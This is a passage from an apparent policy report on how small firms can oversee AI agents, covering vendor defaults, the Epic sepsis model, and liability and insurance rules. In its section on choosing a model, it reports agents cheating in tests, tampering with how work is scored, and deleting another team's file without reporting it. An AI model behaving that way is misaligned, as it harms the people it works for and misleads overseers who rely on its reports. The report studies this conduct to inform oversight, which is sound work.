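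There is little evidence on whether firms use this help. In the NAB survey, 13% of firms wanted a clear checklist of do's and don'ts, so some owners may not know that one exists. Vido (2026) reports in *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses* that 85% of small and medium-sized Australian firms had no formal AI policy about six months after the National AI Centre published its guidance. Vido works for MYOB, the accounting-software company that ran the survey. Many of these firms don't use AI, and some owners may have set tight limits without writing them down.

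The government also sponsors a free self-assessment tool built by Fifth Quadrant. *Discover your responsible AI maturity* explains that the tool rates an organisation's practices, compares them with those of organisations of similar size in the same industry, and suggests improvements. Nearly 250 organisations have completed it, in a country with more than two million businesses.

The organisations' scores can't show whether the tool helps, because Fifth Quadrant reports only one score for each. Of these organisations, 34% planned to start monitoring whether their models become less accurate over time. Fifth Quadrant could invite them all back after a year and see how many had done so. But the keenest organisations would be the most likely to return, so a better test would offer the tool to a random half of a group of firms and later compare the limits that both halves had set on their AI.

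## What the vendor sets by default

Most of the limits in the lettings agency's plan, such as the hourly cap on messages, are settings the vendor could have put in place before the agency installed the product. A vendor's defaults apply unless the deployer changes them, and many small firms never open the settings page. If vendors chose good defaults, a late adopter could be fairly safe with little oversight of its own, and premise 4, that nothing else makes up the shortfall, would be wrong.

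### When two-factor login became the default

The best evidence on defaults comes from two-factor login, such as a password plus a code on a phone. Microsoft began offering it to organisations in 2014 and promoted it heavily, but *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) reports that only about 9% of those organisations' users ever saw a request for a second factor. Weinert, who worked on identity security at Microsoft, attributed this to small businesses wanting the quickest route to working email and said they "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked".

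In October 2019 Microsoft started switching the protection on for new customers, who could turn it off. Within about three months more than 60,000 new organisations had it, and another 5,000 had chosen to add it. Only a few hundred opted out, mostly to use Microsoft's more advanced controls. According to *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022), the defaults covered more than 30 million organisations by 2022, and these had 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft's customers overall. Microsoft then extended the defaults to older customers that had never changed a security setting.

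The 80% figure doesn't come from an experiment. New customers may be smaller than old ones, and small organisations have fewer accounts to break into, which could make the defaults look more effective than they are. But "customers overall" includes the protected ones, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. If half of all customers had the defaults, the other half would have had 1.8 times the average rate of compromise, or nine times the rate of the protected half.

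*Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports a similar result for individual users: after Google switched on two-factor login for more than 150 million people, compromised accounts among them fell by half. This seems to compare the same people before and after the change, so differences between customers matter less, though attackers may also have changed their methods.

Both effects are smaller than Microsoft's estimate that a second factor could stop more than 99.9% of account compromises. Weinert also reported that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts had no second factor. If 91% of all accounts lacked one, accounts with one were about 99% less likely to be hacked. But at the time, most people with a second factor had chosen it or worked for a firm that had, and they were probably careful in other ways too. A default also covers careless people, so it would probably reduce risk less per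 person.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024), which mostly applies from 11 December 2027, requires manufacturers to sell hardware and software with a secure default configuration. Where applicable, security updates must install automatically, with an easy way to opt out, and the product must record relevant internal activity unless the user turns this off. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on other settings for a tailor-made product, which a bank is more likely to do than a lettings agency. The Act deals with cyber security, so it wouldn't stop an AI agent from closing the wrong repair request. It also may not cover a service that runs entirely in the vendor's cloud.

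### Which defaults matter for an AI agent

Two-factor login was an easy default to choose. The same setting suits almost everyone, it adds a few seconds to each login, and Microsoft can often tell when somebody has stolen an account. Defaults for an AI agent are harder to choose because the right setting depends more on the firm.

| Default | A safe choice for a firm that never changes it | What the vendor doesn't know |
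|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Access only to what the first job needs | Which files are sensitive at this firm |
| Approval steps | Ask before payments, deletions and anything else that is hard to undo | Which ordinary-looking messages could do harm |
| Logging and retention | Record inputs, actions and the model version, and keep them for a year | How long a mistake takes to come to light |
| Alerts | Warn a named person, and pause the agent, when activity jumps | Whether the jump has an innocent cause |
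| Automatic updates | Install security fixes at once, but give notice of a new model | Which of the firm's tasks the new model will do worse |
| Off switch | One button that also cancels scheduled jobs and access | Who is on duty, and who can do the work by hand |

Ordinary software is least useful as a guide to AI defaults when it comes to updates. An automatic security fix is nearly always good for a small firm, but a new model may behave differently on tasks the firm has already checked. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from changes in function where technically feasible. An AI vendor that did the same could fix a security flaw overnight and still give customers a month's notice before replacing the model.

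Leading products tend to copy the permissions a firm already has. Anthropic's small-business product keeps the access limits in the software it connects to, and Microsoft launched Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2023 on the same principle. The AI starts with sensible limits at a bank, where staff in one department can't open another department's files, but at the lettings agency it gets the office manager's access to everything. Copied permissions therefore protect firms that were already careful much better than others.

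Products differ more on approval. According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, although this didn't prevent the interruption at its cloud division. Claude Code now relies by default on the automated check that stopped many more dangerous commands than human testers did in Anthropic's experiment. That default would greatly help a firm whose staff approve everything, though one with an attentive expert might prefer both the automated check and human approval.

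The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the deployer to decide which actions need approval. But when a firm keeps the default settings, the vendor makes that decision, usually without knowing what the firm does.

A small firm on one of Anthropic's cheaper plans may be unable to turn on audit logs, however careful it is. Good defaults matter most on the cheapest plan, because its customers are the least likely to have anyone who would notice what is missing.

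### What a vendor can and can't see

A vendor with thousands of customers can find failures that no single small firm would recognise as a pattern. Suppose an agent sends money to the wrong person once in every 100,000 actions. The lettings agency, with 1,000 actions a month, would wait more than eight years on average for one case. A vendor with 10,000 such customers would have 100 cases every month.

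For example, Microsoft studied stolen accounts across many organisations and found that one kind of attack, in which criminals try common passwords on many accounts, came entirely through old login methods. A customer with a single stolen account could hardly have worked that out. Microsoft's new defaults blocked the old login methods.

Outsiders can pool reports of failures too, but less reliably. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as involving destructive actions and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the people who post them are mostly programmers, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often. A vendor knows how many actions its agents took, so it can calculate a failure rate.

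However, the vendor can only count the failures it recognises. A vendor's software can look at every action, which raises r in the formula c = r × v × k × a, and it can pause an agent within seconds, which raises a. The weak factor is k, the chance of recognising the mistake. The vendor's record of a closed repair request looks the same whether or not the boiler works, and the vendor may never hear that a tenant with a newborn spent the night without heating.

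Vendors also have a commercial reason to overlook local differences. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, called it an incentive to "learn the model once and sell it 10 times" in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). He expects a model to behave differently at each hospital unless it relies only on biology, because hospitals admit, test and discharge patients in different ways.

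### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the records vendor Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

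In practice the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight to find one. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. These were the patients an alert could have helped most.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, most of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified cases from hospitals' bills and dated onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed. Singh didn't think Epic had made an error in its analysis. Epic had measured something easy to find in the records, but the hospital needed warnings about patients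 its doctors had missed. Data from more customers would not have fixed this, since their records would have had the same problem.

*Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* gives another example. A records vendor's model for predicting deaths among cancer patients had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.86 in the vendor's own figures.

Epic released a replacement for the sepsis model in August 2022 and said it had started work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents in which Epic adopted a more common definition of sepsis onset and advised each hospital to train the model on its own patients before using it.

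Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the old and new versions of the sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four large health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

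The study also shows why a vendor can't choose some defaults well. To catch 60% of cases, the model had to alert at a score of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan but at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Epic had set 37 for everyone, Michigan would have missed many more cases, while a default of 14 would have given Emory's staff many more false alarms. A hospital can find the right number only by testing the model on its own patients, and independent hospitals are the least likely to do that.

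Training the new version also takes data that small hospitals lack. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on about 250,000 visits from five months at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based system of nine hospitals. Its two smallest hospitals later had 11,215 visits between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one of them would need about 20 years to collect 250,000. It could presumably train the model on fewer visits, but it would see only about nine cases of sepsis a month. The two hospitals didn't need to train their own model because they belong to the system, and the shared model's AUC was 0.89 there, the same as across the whole system.

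Many of Epic's customers haven't moved to the better version. Dutta and colleagues report that 125 healthcare organisations used the old version in May 2025 and 78 used the new one. Wong and colleagues report that by August, three years after Epic released the new version, 95 were using it and more than 100 were still on the old one. Neither paper explains which customers kept the old version. Some may lack the staff to train the new one, and others may simply have left the old one running. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems that had all trained the new version on their own patients, so their results don't show how well it works at a hospital that hasn't done this.

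The case is discouraging for premise 4. The vendor improved the product, but much of the improvement depends on work by the hospitals that deploy it, so those with the least oversight capacity may benefit least.

### Choosing a model without testing it

Some choices that a small firm can't test make a large difference. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with how their work will be scored or by crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

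In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. At the lettings agency, an agent that behaved the same way might clear the repair list by closing the difficult repairs.

Suppose the lettings agency uses GPT-6.2 Astra and catches half of the model's cheating, while the bank uses Gemini 3.8 Flash and catches 90%. On tasks like Gray Swan's, the agency would miss cheating in 0.4% of runs and the bank in 6.3%. The bank's rate would be almost 16 times higher despite its stronger oversight. In the formula for risk, p can vary more between models than 1 − c varies between firms.

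Gray Swan chose scenarios that can reveal cheating, so the 62.8% rate doesn't predict how often an agent would cheat in normal office work, and the ratio between two models' rates may also differ there. A model that does well on one test can do badly on another. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models examined by Britain's AI Security Institute, including leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, took forbidden shortcuts in cyber security tests. The institute used another AI model to look for cheating and regards its rates as lower bounds, because this monitor may have missed some cases.

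Knowing who developed a model isn't enough to tell how often it cheats, either. In Gray Swan's test, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A small firm often buys an AI product built on another company's model and may not know which model that is. The vendor can also replace the model later, perhaps with a cheaper one. The choice of model is therefore another default the vendor sets, and probably one of the most important.

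Public test results partly make up for a small firm's inability to run its own tests. An office manager who knows which model a product runs on can look up its score in a few minutes. The score is much less informative than a test with the agency's own inbox, but it could well be enough to rule out the worst models.

### What it costs to rely on the vendor

Strict defaults can make a product less useful, and customers might turn them off or buy from a less careful rival. Well under 1% of the early organisations opted out of Microsoft's defaults, but a second login factor takes only a few seconds, while an agent that asks permission for everything saves its owner hardly any time. Strict defaults are more likely to last if they limit what the agent can do and seldom interrupt anyone. For example, a vendor could block all payments until the owner enters a maximum amount. That takes a minute,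 and a bank that wants a higher limit can set one.

The second point, about rivals, is harder to answer. A small firm can tell which agent does more but not which is safer, so a careful vendor may lose sales. This is a good argument for legal minimums like those in the Cyber Resilience Act, which apply to every manufacturer in the market.

A vendor that watches for failures also has to look at its customers' business. The lettings agency's messages contain tenants' addresses, debts and sometimes illnesses, and the tenants never agreed to let a software company read them. Some monitoring needs little of this information. A count of outgoing messages would have been enough to pause the agent that emailed 40 tenants the wrong bank details. Reading the messages would help the vendor spot an attacker's hidden instructions, but not a broken boiler. It therefore makes sense for the vendor to start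 with counts, and to have software send any warning that depends on content to the deployer instead of the vendor's staff. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires products to record relevant activity while processing only the data they need.

Relying on a few vendors also concentrates risk, since a thousand firms with the same product can fail on the same day. A vendor can reduce this risk by releasing each update to a few customers first. In the earlier example, a faulty update led a thousand firms to miss 800,000 failures in a year. If the vendor had given the update to ten of those firms for a month, they would have missed about 670 failures and caught about 170, which should be plenty for the vendor to notice the fault and withdraw the update. Staged release doesn't help with a flaw that every version shares, or with a vendor that goes out of business.

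Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what it does, correct it or switch it off. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst in Gray Swan's test, though Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, which aren't open-weight, cheated more.

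A twelve-person agency is unlikely to run an open-weight model itself. It is more likely to buy a product from a vendor that does, and that vendor can still set limits, keep logs and pause the agent. The greater risk is that an IT contractor installs an open-weight model to save its clients money and then leaves it unattended. Running a model in-house keeps the tenants' data in the office and lets the firm decide when the model changes. But the firm then has to do most of the vendor's work itself, which suits a bank much better than a lettings agency.

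## Who should bear liability when the deployer cannot oversee

A vendor can pause a faulty agent within seconds, but watching for faults costs money. If the vendor does nothing, most of the harm falls on its customers and the people they serve. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can change which precautions vendors and deployers find worth taking. Small late adopters are a hard case because they may be unable to prevent the harm or pay for it.

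### The cheapest precaution and the firm that can't pay

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. That usually means holding liable whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, because they will then weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm it would prevent.

A firm can't lose more than it owns, so if it could cause harm worth more than its assets, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, described this limit on liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

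In an invented example, a firm's AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing £1 million of harm to other people. Monitoring the agent costs the firm £5,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.2%.

| In one year | Without monitoring | With monitoring | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | £10,000 | £2,000 | £8,000 |
| Expected liability of a firm with £100,000 in assets | £1,000 | £200 | £800 |

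Monitoring costs £5,000 and prevents £8,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the firm can never pay more than £100,000, so monitoring saves it only £800 in expected damages, and it does not monitor. It would need assets of at least £625,000 (£5,000 ÷ 0.008) for monitoring to pay for itself.

Suppose the vendor could achieve the same reduction for £200 per customer, because one team and one set of software can watch every customer's agent. The vendor is then the cheapest avoider by a wide margin, and liability would give it a reason to act.

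The example doesn't quite prove that liability has to move to the vendor. If the vendor offered monitoring as a £200 extra, even the firm with £100,000 should buy it, because it would save £800 in expected liability. Liability could stay with deployers if vendors sold good monitoring and customers could recognise it. But a twelve-person lettings agency usually can't tell whether monitoring is good, and that is as much of a problem as its small bank balance.

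A judgment-proof firm still has reason to take very cheap precautions. If a payment cap costing £20 halved the 1% risk, it would reduce the firm's expected losses by £500. Liability can therefore push a poor firm to set simple limits, but not to hire a specialist. A court could treat those limits as the minimum standard of care.

Large firms can also escape liability because many victims never find out what happened. An applicant may never learn, for example, that they were rejected over a badly summarised reference. If only one victim in ten sued, monitoring would save a bank £800 in expected liability, the same amount it would save the firm with almost nothing to lose. The bank's ability to pay damages would then give it no extra incentive to monitor.

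No single party is the cheapest avoider of every failure. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test as which party is best placed to weigh the harm against the cost of avoiding it and act on the answer. The developer or vendor is best placed to do this for a flaw in the model or a dangerous default, but if the agent wrongly marks a boiler as repaired, the agency is best placed because it can ring the tenant.

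### European law

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act (2024) places duties on firms that deploy "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These firms must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

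Article 26 has no exemption for small deployers. Several of the Act's allowances for small firms, such as simpler technical documents, help those that build AI. The main allowance for a small deployer is a lower maximum fine. A large firm that breaks the deployer duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while for a small or medium-sized firm the limit is whichever is lower. A lettings agency with a turnover of €1 million would risk €30,000 at most. The law firm DLA Piper notes that amendments in 2026 extended some of the relief for small firms to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger.

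The same amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties less than a week before the original deadline, according to ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026). ACT, a technology trade association, had told policymakers that these duties were disproportionate for small companies. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit. Other high-risk rules do not apply until 2028.

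Firms also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI; they only have to support that knowledge, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out.

A lettings agency in Dublin that uses an AI agent to answer tenants and book repairs would mostly fall outside these duties. They would probably apply if the agency bought a tool to score applicants' creditworthiness. The Act's duties on small firms are heaviest when they use AI for decisions that seriously affect people. This is sensible, but it leaves out much of the harm an ordinary office agent can cause.

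Fines under the AI Act don't compensate victims, but victims can seek compensation under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Directive counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Victims often struggle to prove how an AI system failed, so under the Directive courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

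The most relevant rule for late adopters is that an injured person can recover in full from the manufacturer of a defective product, even if the deployer's carelessness contributed to the harm and the deployer has no money. If a defective agent closes a repair request and a tenant falls ill in an unheated flat, the vendor, as manufacturer, can't reduce the compensation by arguing that the agency should have noticed. It also can't limit what it owes the tenant by contract.

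But under the Directive only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim didn't use for work. The Dublin agency couldn't claim for a deleted client database, and an applicant couldn't claim for losing a flat. Many of the mistakes an office agent is likely to make cause people to lose money or opportunities without injuring them, so the victims have to rely on each country's ordinary law.

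The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of those claims easier, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Calls for a liability law have resumed after recent incidents with AI agents.

### Colorado and Congress

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, but repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about housing, jobs, credit, insurance, education, health care and essential government services.

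The law covers home rentals, so a lettings agency in Denver that used AI to rank applicants would have to tell them about the AI, explain each rejection within 30 days, keep records for three years and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law doesn't cover routine scheduling or customer service, so it wouldn't apply to an agency using AI only to book viewings.

The Act's definition of a proper human review closely resembles the formula for catching mistakes. The reviewer must be trained, look at the primary evidence, have the authority to overrule the system, and know the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. A small agency can do this for a few rejected applicants a month, though it depends on the vendor for some of the information.

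Under this law, the term "developer" includes companies that sell a covered system. Developers must describe the system's known limitations, explain how to monitor it, and notify every deployer of updates likely to affect the results, including changes to default settings. This gives deployers some of the information vendors have, without requiring deployers to run their own tests.

The allowance for small deployers is less clear. The sections that set out the duties contain no exemption by size. LawFuel reports an exemption for employers with 40 or fewer staff, down from 50 under the old law, but advises firms to check the enrolled text. A twelve-person agency would be unwise to rely on the reported exemption.

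Under Colorado's old AI law, developers and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, which means a victim could collect the full damages from either. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law divides liability according to each party's fault, and limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract.

Suppose a judge assigns 60% of the liability for a $1 million harm to a deployer with $100,000 in assets, and the other 40% to the vendor. Under the old rule, the victim could collect the full $1 million from the vendor. Under the new one, the victim gets $400,000 from the vendor and $100,000 from the deployer, and loses the remaining $500,000. Dividing liability by fault seems fair between the two companies, but the victim bears the loss when the deployer can't pay its share.

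Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that people can still sue under other laws if a covered system unlawfully discriminates against them.

Congress may put more of the burden on developers. In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as a floor that states could build on. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A tenant harmed by an agency's AI agent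 could presumably use such a rule, but the agency itself might not count as a third party.

The draft isn't law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Other proposals treat liability differently. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators want both the makers and the users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

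### Who answers for the system in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia applied older law to an AI chatbot's mistake. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares. It wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was less reliable than another.

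The Air Canada decision was a small-claims ruling that doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't consider whether a vendor should share the cost. But its reasoning doesn't depend on the airline's size. A lettings agency whose AI agent promises a tenant a rent reduction could face the same argument, and having nobody to check the agent would be a poor defence.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the other case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. Every company turned him down, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, the software vendor, for discrimination, but did not sue the employers.

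A federal court in California accepted that Workday could be the employers' legal agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. HR Dive reports that in 2025 the court provisionally allowed a nationwide group claim for age discrimination.

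On 22 June 2026, in *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin granted part of Workday's motion to dismiss but let claims under California's employment law continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the judge found a sufficient link to California because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminates.

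If the agent theory survives, vendors will be most exposed to liability where customers leave the decision to the software. Firms without oversight capacity are especially likely to do that, so vendors could bear more liability for them than for other customers. But the theory comes from discrimination law and would be hard to extend to harms such as a deleted database or an unpaid invoice.

### Contracts that send the risk back

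Whatever rights the law gives victims, vendors and deployers can decide by contract which of them finally pays. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, claims in a model bill for US states that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to firms with little ability to test the models. Its earlier paper on European law (Future of Life Institute, 2023) included an annex of AI providers' clauses limiting their liability.

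A common clause limits the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the lettings agency pays £100 a month, the limit is £1,200. Spending £200 on monitoring, as in the earlier example, would then save the vendor only £9.60 a year in expected liability (0.8% of £1,200). A rich vendor with this contract has even less reason to monitor than the firm with £100,000, unless victims can sue it directly.

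Vendors have a reasonable argument for limiting their liability. The same £100 agent might book viewings at one firm and approve large payments at another, and the vendor can't see which customers are careless. Without a limit, it would have to charge every customer for the risks the worst ones take. But vendors accept liability for some risks they understand well. Several large AI companies, for example, promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. So limiting liability for other failures is partly a commercial choice.

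A bank can negotiate its liability terms with an AI vendor, but a lettings agency has to accept the vendor's standard ones. British courts can strike down unreasonable limits on liability in those terms under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, though the Act may not apply if the contract is under British law only because the parties chose it. Even when it does apply, an agency that has lost £10,000 is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit.

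Colorado's new law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory acts with a covered system. The rule covers only discrimination, so liability for other losses still depends on the contract. It applies to both vendors and the organizations that use their tools, so an agency that misused a tool couldn't pass the claim to the vendor. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises clients to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

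### What insurers will cover

Insurance could solve the judgment-proof problem by giving a small firm the money to pay damages. A lettings agency might assume that its existing policy covers its AI agent's mistakes, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, whose ISO business drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, drew up a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover.

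A firm may discover an exclusion only when it makes a claim. Small firms are probably most at risk, because they renew standard policies without a broker who reads the changes. An agency whose claim is excluded has only its £100,000 in assets to cover the loss.

Other insurers sell cover made for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that can pay when a model performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting claims. Another start-up, AIUC, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for them.

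Policies like these could provide some of the testing that small firms can't do themselves, because the insurer needs to know how well the system works before it sets a price. However, assessing one lettings agency's setup may cost more than the premium. An insurer would do better to assess the product once and cover every customer who uses it with standard limits, though a faulty update from the vendor would then expose the insurer to losses at all of those customers at once.

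### Four ways to divide the bill

We can extend the earlier example to compare four allocations of liability. The agent again has a 1% yearly chance of causing £1 million of harm, and the deployer has £100,000. The vendor can monitor the agent for £200 per customer, which removes 80% of the risk. The deployer can set a payment cap for £20, which halves whatever risk remains. Customers don't buy monitoring because they can't tell whether it works.

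Under the shared rule in the table, the deployer pays the first £50,000 of any claim and the vendor pays the rest. In the insured pool, every deployer must hold £1 million of cover, and running the insurance adds a quarter to the cost of claims. The cost column is the sum of precautions, expected harm and any insurance overhead.

| Who pays | Precautions taken | Yearly cost per customer | What the victim receives |
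|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Payment cap | £5,020 | £100,000 |
| Vendor | Monitoring | £2,200 | £1 million, if the vendor can pay |
| Shared | Both | £1,220 | £1 million, if the vendor can pay |
| Insured pool that requires both precautions | Both | £1,470 | £1 million |
| Insured pool that requires neither | None | £12,500 | £1 million |

Deployer liability neither deters harm nor compensates victims well in this example. It would work much better if the deployer were a bank, which can pay the full £1 million and therefore has reason to monitor. The great advantage of deployer liability is simplicity, since the victim usually knows which firm they dealt with but may not know which company built its software.

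If the vendor is liable, it will monitor the agent, but the agency will have no reason to spend even £20 on a cap. The vendor would also have to charge about £2,200 more a year to cover monitoring and claims, almost tripling the price for an agency that now pays £1,200. Some agencies would give up the agent, which is the right result if the agent is worth less to them than the harm it is expected to cause.

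Critics of strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it wasn't careless, say it would discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability makes developers pay only for the harm they cause. This is a good answer if developers also collect most of the benefit. If an agent produces £5,000 of value and £3,000 of harm but earns the developer only £1,200, strict liability could stop the developer from selling an agent whose value exceeds its harm, unless the developer can raise the price.

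Ramakrishnan (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that relying only on liability after the fact is inadequate and in some respects perverse. Society depends on frontier developers to discover the risks, but a company that looks hard for faults may, for example, produce the evidence that loses it a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan wants regulation before release, with government or credibly neutral experts checking the developers' work. This argument concerns frontier models more than a vendor's payment settings, but a vendor could also decide that not counting its agent's mistakes is safer.

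Vendors can also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. A vendor with 1,000 customers would expect two £1 million harms a year even with monitoring. If a bad update caused 50 such harms in a week, a start-up with £5 million could pay only a tenth of the claims. Making the developer of the underlying model liable as well would give victims a richer company to sue, but the developer may have had nothing to do with the vendor's mistake.

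The shared rule is the cheapest in the table because it gives each party a reason to do what it does best. This depends on the £50,000 share being large enough to influence the agency but small enough for it to pay. In practice, sharing would cost more than the table shows, since the two companies would argue about whether the model, the settings or the staff caused the harm. Settling that argument requires logs, which the vendor usually controls. A law could address some of this problem by presuming that the vendor is at fault if it can't produce them.

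A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would spread liability along the chain. It would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model, allow joint and several liability, and base each company's share on its contribution to the harm. The victim could collect full damages from one company, which would then have to recover the other companies' shares from them. This protects victims much better than Colorado's division by fault when the deployer cannot pay. The institute is mainly concerned with frontier developers, however, so its bills may do little about a vendor that builds a bad product on a good model.

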